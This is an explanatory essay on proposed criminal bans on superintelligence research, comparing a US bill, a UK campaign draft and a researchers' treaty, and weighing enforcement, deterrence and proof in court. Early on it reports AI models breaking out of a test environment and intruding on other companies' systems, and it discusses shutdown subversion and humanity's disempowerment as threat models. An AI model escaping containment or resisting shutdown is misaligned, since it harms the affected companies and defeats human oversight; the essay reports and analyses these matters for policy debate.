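# Criminal bans on AI research: whether governments can enforce them, and how the law reaches software across borders

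## What would a criminal ban on AI research forbid?

A criminal ban on AI research makes it a crime to do some part of the work of making artificial intelligence more capable, punishable by prison or criminal fines. Under licensing, a developer may go ahead once a regulator has agreed. Civil penalties fine an offender without a criminal conviction. In 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills that would impose criminal penalties for developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), generally meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A draft treaty from November 2025 would also outlaw some AI research in every country that joined.

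All three stem from a fear of losing control of AI. The draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. They argue that engineers cannot give a trained AI system a particular goal by hand or say with certainty why it made a given choice, and they think that a superintelligence built by present methods could disempower or kill humanity. The sponsors of the American bill point to events of summer 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models.

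People who share the fears behind a ban may still doubt that it would work. A ban changes little unless the authorities can find the forbidden work, prove it in court and reach the people behind it. AI work can be hidden and moved between countries, which makes enforcement harder. How much harder depends on which act the law forbids.

### What goes into an AI system

A current AI system consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with arbitrary values, run the system on a large amount of text, images or computer code, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They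 repeat these steps an enormous number of times.

Progress in AI depends on three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a system, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Algorithms are the methods, including the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the techniques that make training stable and efficient. Data is what the system learns from.

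Compute is the easiest of the three to count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total over a whole training run measures the size of the run. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. An H100, the Nvidia processor that serves as a common yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training, and a well-run project might get half of that in practice. Sixteen H100s would then need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Ten thousand of them would pass 10^25 in under a month. (These are rough sums, and newer chips shorten the times.)

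A law that limits compute but not algorithms would weaken every year, because better algorithms need less compute to reach the same capability. Historical trends suggest that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, Scher and colleagues report. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and eventually an ordinary consumer computer would be enough. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

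All this produces a file containing the model's weights. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Although the training run may have cost millions of dollars, copying the file costs almost nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the system or train it further for a purpose its maker never intended. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Examples are DeepSeek-R1, from China, and gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI.

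### Five acts that a law can target

A legislature that wants to halt AI progress can restrict large training runs. These runs need thousands of expensive chips, either in one place or closely connected, and a threshold in FLOP (the number of computing operations used in training) gives developers a clear limit. But the threshold measures computation, which is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set their limit low.

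Research on methods is much harder to target. It consists of people thinking, writing code and running experiments, some of them small, and much of it looks the same whether the aim is a better translation tool or a more capable general system. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but include them anyway, because better algorithms would keep raising capability even if compute were capped. They also worry that other approaches to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would not affect them.

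A law can instead forbid owning more than a certain number of chips, or keeping them outside approved sites. The authorities then do not have to prove what the chips were used for, but the law also applies to owners who were doing nothing dangerous. A law can also forbid the release of model weights. Timing matters most for this kind of ban, because prosecuting the publisher after release does not remove the copies already in circulation.

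Deployment means offering or using a finished system. It is the most visible of the five acts when the system serves the public, but it comes last. By then, the weights exist and a company or government can run them privately. Scher and colleagues emphasize that if someone has already trained a system that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, the authorities must control every use of it as well as all further training, which takes much more intrusive supervision.

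### What the three proposals would prohibit

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress on 23 September. Some coverage gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office, described the bill as "forthcoming".

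*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mainly prohibits developing or deploying superintelligence. In the version that Sanders and Casar circulated on 3 September, a system counts as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance over a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The announcement of the same day added systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

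The wording had changed by the day the bill was introduced. The sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" or, as before, has the capacity to destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier word, "match", would cover a system that is only as good as people at a broad range of tasks, which several companies are trying to build as a commercial product. "Exceeds" in most domains is a much higher bar. The clause about easy modification also matters, especially for open-weight models, which strangers can and do alter. These are the sponsors' descriptions, and a court would go by the bill's own text.

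The same bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the sponsors' summary gives no number. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, and the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

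The British proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system by the damage it could do to national security, not by comparison with human intelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an ASI system as one that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition in the bill that Sobel introduced, which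 is almost word for word the same. The details that follow come from ControlAI's draft, and the version printed by Parliament may differ.

Anyone who waited for a system of that power to appear before prosecuting would be too late, so the draft reaches back to what it calls precursors. There are three sorts:

- *Resources* are measurable inputs, starting with compute. The draft does not forbid their possession. Suppliers whom the Home Secretary designates must keep a register of who gets how much and, so far as they know, for what purpose, and every supplier must report a suspicion that a customer is breaking the law.
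- *Skills* are capabilities of an AI system that indicate closeness to ASI. The draft names four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers must take prescribed precautions against material improvements in them, such as filtering the training data.
- *Accelerants* are research goals that would make ASI much more feasible. The one the draft names is automated AI research and development, where AI systems acting with material autonomy carry out a substantial part of the work of improving AI. The description extends to automated design of AI chips.

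Intentional work on an accelerant is a separate offence. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as facilitating the development of ASI, which falls under the main prohibition. On a literal reading, a firm that set out to build an AI agent able to earn enough money, unsupervised, to rent its own servers would be committing the most serious offence in the draft, even if the firm's plans never mentioned superintelligence.

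Scher and colleagues avoid needing an enforceable definition of superintelligence by basing their prohibitions on quantities of computing and kinds of research. Their treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and inspectors would check that they used only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. No one could keep chips with more combined computing capacity than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. This hardware limit only partly enforces the limits on training. By the earlier calculation, a cluster of the permitted size could cross the lower threshold in two weeks, though it would take years to reach the upper one.

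The treaty would restrict two kinds of research: work that advances AI towards superintelligence, and work that would undermine the checks on compliance. A technique for training large models on scattered home computers would presumably be the second kind, even if it made no model more capable. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty explicitly exempts safe, specific applications such as self-driving cars.

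The treaty would forbid training new models on the scale of some well-known existing ones. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Training runs of that size would fall below the threshold of the American pause, if Landes has the threshold right.

### Intent and punishment

A crime usually depends on what the accused had in mind as well as what he did, but the sponsors' summary of the American bill names no mental state. According to the summary, the bill would penalise anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Organisations could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to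 dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Because the penalties also cover the pauses, people could go to prison for ordinary frontier development, which companies already do, as well as for building a kind of machine that does not yet exist.

The British draft is much more explicit. A person commits the main offence by intentionally working to develop or facilitate an ASI system, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. A person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that the work would develop or facilitate ASI, and they either failed to give that risk due consideration or went ahead despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

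Two presumptions then help the prosecutor. The law presumes a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. A relevant failure to take the prescribed precautions also establishes recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Suppose a laboratory trains a general programming model, skips a required step in filtering the data, and finds that the model has become much better at breaking into computers without human help. Even though the laboratory wanted a programming tool, it would start its trial with both parts of the test against it. It is uncertain whether judges and juries would accept such definitions and presumptions.

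A person charged with intentional development cannot use as a defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was a sideline of other research. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence, whether or not they are in charge, also counts as having committed it, unless they can show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. At sentencing, the court must consider the offender's role, seniority and cooperation.

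The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment, both for the main offence and for work on an accelerant. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover while the offence continues. On conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture of the relevant weights, training data, code and hardware, including every copy and backup, and then their destruction unless investigators need them as evidence. Obstructing an inspector or concealing information carries up to two years in prison. The draft also requires the government to set up a self-reporting scheme for accidents, reduced liability for people who inform on others before coming under investigation themselves, and immunity for whistleblowers who acted in good faith.

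Parts of the draft are plainly unfinished. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions refers to a subsection that contains no offence; the offence is two subsections later. The draft is clearer about its geographic reach, which is modest. It applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, though it covers someone who directs that work from abroad. It does not cover activities that take place wholly outside the country.

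A treaty binds states, so the one Scher and colleagues propose would reach individuals only through national law. Each member would have to prohibit the restricted research and punish violations. The proposal's main text sets no prison term and no common test of intent, so penalties could range from a fine in one member state to decades in prison in another.

| Proposal | Acts it would forbid | Mental state | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
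|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Development or deployment of ASI; advanced AI development during a pause | None named in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | In committee in both chambers at last report; Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, campaign draft) | Development, facilitation, deployment or operation of ASI; automated AI research | Intent or recklessness for development and facilitation; intent for the rest | Up to life in prison; for companies, up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Private member's bill without government support; not law |
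| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; restricted research; more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Left to national law | Left to national law | Proposal by researchers; not in force |

### Where the proposals stand

None of the three is law. The American bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, was still in committee in both chambers after the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Landes. Unless passed, it will lapse when the current Congress ends at the start of January 2027. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The sponsors could then change the definitions again.

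Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government had declined in September to support the ban while it explored narrower measures on national security. By the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was seeking an international agreement on human control of AI, with independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents. His plan, in 10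 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, includes no criminal prohibition.

Other American bills would attach criminal penalties to much narrower kinds of AI work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced one in January 2025 that would cut AI ties with China, including joint research, with up to 20 years in prison for some breaches. In Tennessee, SB 1493 and its House counterpart, HB 1455, as filed, would make it a felony to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support or act as a companion. Neither proposal would limit how far a laboratory could advance general AI capabilities, as long as it avoided the prohibited ties with China and the prohibited kinds of training.

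No country appears to have enacted a general criminal ban on AI research. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI described Sobel's bill as the world's first to prohibit superintelligence (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). He has an interest in the claim, but the dates are consistent with it. The American bill reached Congress two weeks later, and in late 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no political will anywhere for the treaty they had drafted.

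## Does a ban have to be airtight to be worth having?

Some people would break any of these laws. Researchers might carry on out of ambition or conviction, and a government might run a secret project. If one hidden success could cause the disaster that lawmakers fear, a ban that some people evade may seem pointless. Supporters of a ban reply that stopping most of the work would delay superintelligence by years or decades, and that the few remaining projects might never succeed.

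### What would be left of the research

Companies doing frontier AI research, the work that pushes the most capable systems further, currently pay very high salaries. Investors put in billions, researchers read one another's papers, and the largest experiments run on thousands of chips. Most researchers and investors obey the law, and not only because they fear prison, so a ban would lead most of them to stop. Those who carried on would have to do without the salaries, capital, publications and large facilities. They would probably work in smaller groups, test fewer ideas and make slower progress.

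In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a ban is worth having even if some people evade it. They expect that outlawing the publication of clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form an underground network to share results, but such a network would have far less funding than AI research has now.

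Scher (2026), who also co-wrote the draft treaty, gives a less optimistic estimate in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He expects total effort on frontier research to fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level if an international agreement made the work illegal. Prison and social stigma would deter researchers, and investors would withdraw as their legal and financial risks grew. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. It also assumes a worldwide agreement, so it is not an estimate of what an American or British law would achieve alone.

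Neither number comes from data, and all three authors work for an organisation that wants a ban. The estimates are also far apart. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter at the frontier. Out of 30,000, the 0.1% whom Yudkowsky and Soares expect to continue would be 30 people, while 10% would be 3,000, enough to staff a large company. This comparison is rough because effort includes money and chips as well as people. Some insiders would presumably stop willingly. The Los Angeles Times reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, though their endorsements are little evidence of how their colleagues would behave.

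In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, criticises the assumption that a rule is worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. She calls this a bad mental habit, because real outcomes usually depend on finite quantities, though she grants that her diagnosis may be unfair. One of her examples is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. She uses this to show that fairly minor obstacles can delay even a very valuable technology.

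### How much slower would research become?

Suppose the speed of research varies with effort raised to some power *a*. If *a* is 1, halving the effort halves the speed. If *a* is less than 1, extra effort helps less and less, because teams repeat one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a parameter for it. This duplication also weakens a ban. If twenty teams are largely repeating each other's experiments, closing nineteen of them slows progress by much less than 95%.

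If research effort falls to 5% of its former level, which is within Scher's range, the slowdown depends on *a*. With *a* = 1, research becomes 20 times slower, and work that would have taken five years takes a hundred. With *a* = 0.5, speed falls to the square root of 0.05, or about 22% of what it was, so research is about 4.5 times slower and the same work takes 22 years. Published models use similar values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 3/4 for the number of researchers, following earlier work in economics. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses 1/2 as an illustrative exponent for research compute, so that four times the compute doubles the speed.

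| Effort that remains | Times slower if *a* = 1 | Times slower if *a* = 0.75 | Times slower if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 32 | 10 |

The table helps reconcile the value of an imperfect ban with Yudkowsky's claim, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, that a ban on superintelligence has to be effective everywhere to accomplish anything. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would delay the same outcome by less than 5%, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it. With *a* = 0.5, the delay is under 3%. Most of the slowdown comes from removing the last tenth of the effort. If a country with 40% of the world's research stayed out, full compliance everywhere else would slow progress by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.5. A worldwide ban that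 a few scattered people ignored would slow it far more.

Nobody knows the value of *a*, or whether one number can describe AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates of the returns to research effort come from years in which compute and software improved together, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. The data on effort are also poor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a company's total headcount does not show how many of its employees do research.

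A covert project might be slower than the formula implies, because some methods greatly improve results only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, brings fairly small gains when developers have little training compute. According to Scher, people in the industry report that many ideas that work in small experiments do poorly in large ones. A group with only a few hidden chips would struggle to tell which of its ideas were worth pursuing.

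But a covert project's stock of chips might grow. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute quadruples every year. Covert projects that started with 5% of the pre-ban compute and grew at that rate would reach the pre-ban level in a little over two years. The slowdown lasts only if the authorities also keep new chips away from these projects.

### When one success is enough

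Slower research does not by itself make a disaster unlikely. A law against theft is useful even if some thieves escape, because halving the number of thefts roughly halves the losses. But if the fears behind the bills are right, the first successful superintelligence project could do all the harm on its own.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examines both kinds of harm. He illustrates harm that adds up with a much worse version of global warming, in which very many people each do slight damage. For the other kind, he imagines a weapon of mass destruction so easy to make that small groups or even individuals could use it. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If one such person is enough to destroy civilisation, reducing their number does nothing unless it reaches zero.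 Deterrence would be inadequate even if every offender were certain to be caught.

Halving the group of potential attackers does little good even when the disaster needs more than one of them. Bostrom suggests that it would cut the risk by 5% or 10%. We do not know in advance whether a new weapon would need one attacker, a thousand or a million, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the group shrinks it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of a range three powers wide and 5% of a range six powers wide. By the same arithmetic, cutting the group by 95% would lower the risk by between 22% and 43%, which is considerable but much less than 95%.

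Bostrom's most pessimistic case assumes that anyone who tries will succeed. Superintelligence, which nobody has yet built, is presumably much harder to achieve. If each covert project will probably fail, the number of projects matters a great deal, even though one success would be enough.

Imagine 20 covert projects, each with a 0.5% chance of success in any year. The chance that one project fails in a given year is 0.995. The chance that all 20 fail for ten years is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. With two projects instead of 20, the chance of a success is about 9.5%. These are invented numbers, and the result is very sensitive to how hard the task is:

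| Covert projects | Ten-year risk at 0.05% a year each | Ten-year risk at 0.5% a year each | Ten-year risk at 5% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 64% |

If each project is very unlikely to build superintelligence, halving the number of projects almost halves the risk, much as halving the number of thieves would almost halve theft. If each project has a 5% chance every year, halving the number achieves almost nothing, and even with only two projects, at least one is more likely than not to succeed within ten years. So a ban can miss some projects and still be useful while superintelligence is hard to build, but it has to be much closer to airtight as the task gets easier. Bostrom himself describes an early period in which a dangerous technology still needs special equipment and expertise, when closer screening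 of the few people able to use it could give other protections time to develop. Frontier AI seems closer to that situation than to a weapon anyone could make at home, because it requires thousands of chips and rare skills.

The result depends on three assumptions. One is that the projects are independent, but they would all face some of the same unknowns. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody can build superintelligence with the chips a covert project can hide, and that otherwise each project has a 1% chance every year. Each project's average annual chance is still 0.5%, but the ten-year risk from 20 projects drops from 63% to 43%, while the risk from two barely changes. Closing 18 projects then reduces the risk by less than the simple calculation suggests. Cooperation would have the opposite effect, because covert groups that shared their results would each have a better chance than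 they would alone.

The calculation also keeps each project's yearly chance of success constant for ten years, but better algorithms would raise it. If it started at 0.5% and doubled every two years, two projects would have a 47% chance of at least one success within the decade. With 20 projects, at least one success would be almost certain. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if powerful AI could be trained on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would be onerous and would fail sooner.

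The weakest assumption is that people do the research, since the threat of prison can deter only people. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. After that point, a covert project would still need chips but would no longer need experts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a scenario in which AI that outperforms top human experts makes research ten times as fast as it is with AI that automates only coding, on the same compute. That gain would more than cancel a 4.5-fold slowdown. A covert group would first have to build, steal or download such a system, so a ban that came before these systems existed would have a much better chance of working.

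### Who would carry on?

The examples so far have treated all successful projects as equally dangerous, but the developers who obey a ban may be the ones the public would most want to do the work. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that if superintelligence is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it. It imagines criminals and terrorists working with leaked code in underground laboratories, and claims that the only real protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, is more worried about other countries. He wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but he opposes the bill, partly because he thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that it fell behind.

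This is a serious objection, and a rough calculation can show when it succeeds. The risk is the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that it leads to disaster. Suppose that, without a ban, open and fairly careful companies would certainly build one within ten years, with a 20% chance of disaster, and that a superintelligence from a covert project would certainly lead to disaster. If the ban left two covert projects like those in the main example, the risk over the same ten years would be 9.5%, less than half the risk without a ban. If it left 20, the risk would be 63%, about three times the risk without a ban.

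People disagree about how much safety the world loses when careful companies stop. Scher and colleagues maintain that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align an advanced AI, which means making its goals match human values. If they are right, a careful company would probably fail too, so the world would lose little safety if a ban stopped it. Someone who thinks a responsible laboratory has a good chance of success should take the objection much more seriously, and would need stronger evidence that a ban could keep covert projects few and weak.

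The answer also depends on who would break the ban. Scher considers established AI companies highly competent but generally law-abiding, so most of them would presumably stop frontier research. He expects rogue academics and small groups to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a completely new approach. Underground laboratories are therefore a fairly weak threat for now, but they would become a stronger one if criminals got hold of an advanced model, as Mindplex's mention of leaked code implies.

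Secret state projects are a much harder case. A government can supply money, experts and hidden data centres, and the scientists it hires need not fear that it will prosecute them. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem in checking compliance. Scher and colleagues agree that if only cautious actors stop, others will carry on towards superintelligence, so they propose a treaty. Yudkowsky would also have the treaty's members destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. The argument for an imperfect ban is therefore fairly persuasive about private offenders, but it relies on measures other than criminal law to deal with states.

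### When is a delay worth having?

A ban that eventually failed could still be worthwhile if people used the delay well. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers do not think anyone can prevent superintelligence altogether, but believe people can slow it enough for the world to be ready. The draft treaty sets no date, but Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades.

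Delay can also help by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom argues that protective technologies should ideally come before the dangerous ones they protect against, so it can be useful to "buy a little time" even if every possible invention will be made in the end. He adds that this is no solution where protection is much harder to develop than the dangerous technology. Delay then postpones the disaster without making it less likely, though the extra years have some value of their own.

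A delay reduces the danger only if safety research or some other protection advances faster than the banned work. Suppose superintelligence is five years away at full effort, and the research needed to control it will take fifteen years. Halving the effort on superintelligence would give researchers at most ten years in total, which is too few. Cutting it to 10% would give them about sixteen years, just enough, even with *a* = 0.5. But if the ban also slowed safety research, for example by closing the laboratories where it happens, the delay might not reduce the danger at all.

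A ban could also free resources for safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which a developer uses half of its compute to make AI more capable and 5% for safety. Moving a tenth of the capabilities compute to safety research would double the compute for safety. A ban would not automatically cause this shift, and a company that could no longer sell better models might cut both.

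Some people doubt that early delay helps at all. One objection that Grace collects is that safety research is nearly useless until dangerous systems are close, so the best plan is to get as near as possible and then stop. Another is that faster progress now would be smoother, and that smoothness matters more than extra time. A long ban could indeed lead to abrupt progress when it lapsed, if companies had kept buying chips for permitted uses and so had a large stock ready for training.

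Delay also harms people who would have benefited from superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, he favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level AI), then pausing briefly before full deployment. That schedule would rule out a ban lasting decades.

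The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, while someone who cares mainly about people now alive would want to know how many of them would die during the delay. Bostrom says he set aside the question of which timing would minimise the risk to humanity as a whole, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who discusses the paper in *full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

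A ban's length could depend on progress in safety instead of a fixed date. Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. He prefers this condition to a permanent prohibition, which only another act of Congress could undo, because the condition would give companies an incentive to meet the standard.

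## Could prosecutors prove the crime, and would the courts uphold the law?

The threat of prison will stop few researchers if prosecutors cannot win cases. In England and the United States, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the forbidden act with the state of mind the law requires. Where many people share the work, it must also show what each defendant contributed. Even a defendant who plainly broke the law can argue that the law violates the constitution or human rights. How hard it would be to prove the crime and defend the law in court depends largely on how the legislature words the offence.

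### Counting operations or judging a machine

An offence based on a quantity is the easiest to prove. Suppose a law adopted the limit of 10^24 FLOP from the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. The prosecutor would multiply the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use. A thousand H100s running for thirty days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of capacity the total would be just above the limit, and at 35% just below it. In a case this close, rental invoices and electricity bills would leave doubt about whether the run exceeded the limit, so the prosecutor would need the training logs. A run ten times over the limit would be much easier to prove.

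The statute would still have to define a single training run. Otherwise a developer could split its training into stages, each below the compute limit, or claim that it was only refining an existing model. But a legislature can settle these points in advance. Prosecutors could also prove the mental state fairly easily, because developers plan and pay for their compute before they use it.

Several American bills use numerical thresholds to define AI systems. One in the Illinois General Assembly calls a model "frontier" if its training used more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of compute. S. 2938, a US Senate bill from 2025, defines one category by training compute and another by ability. According to Congress Docket, an "advanced" system is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a federal testing programme that would look for superintelligence,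 which the bill defines by what the AI can do. Specialists in this programme would assess the AI's abilities, so a jury would seldom have to.

In a prosecution for building superintelligence, the jury would have to decide whether the system was superintelligent. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026 sets the threshold at abilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

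In a trial over Astra under that wording, a prosecution expert could list tasks that the model does as well as a competent person, such as translating a letter, fixing a program or solving an exam problem. "Broad range" sets no minimum, and the words "or tasks" allow the prosecutor to count narrow tasks one by one. The defence expert would ask which humans the model should be compared with, since a model can draft a contract better than most adults but worse than an experienced solicitor. She could also point to projects that last for months, or to work where one unnoticed mistake ruins the result. Test scores would not necessarily settle the argument, because they depend on the tools the model has, how long it may work and whether anyone corrects it. Two honest experts could accept every score and still disagree about whether Astra met the definition.

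The later wording, which Common Dreams quotes, requires a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". This helps the defence, but deciding what counts as "most" requires a list of the domains, and experts have not agreed on one.

Prosecutors might not need to prove that a system is superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the American bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, starting with the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and using it only inside a company would count as deployment. Because the ban covers possession, it might apply to someone who had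 only downloaded an open-weight model with one of these characteristics.

Del Schlangen of Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories already have. The bill's sponsors gave this argument some support when they claimed, in a press release reprinted by Orlando Advocate, that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A defendant could reply that doubling the pace is not "greatly" accelerating it, or that a tool which helps researchers does not automate their work. Schlangen's reading is plausible, but a press release would be weak evidence in court of what a particular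 model can do.

### What did the developer intend?

According to Reason, the American bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. ControlAI's draft for the United Kingdom shows in more detail how a court might deal with both.

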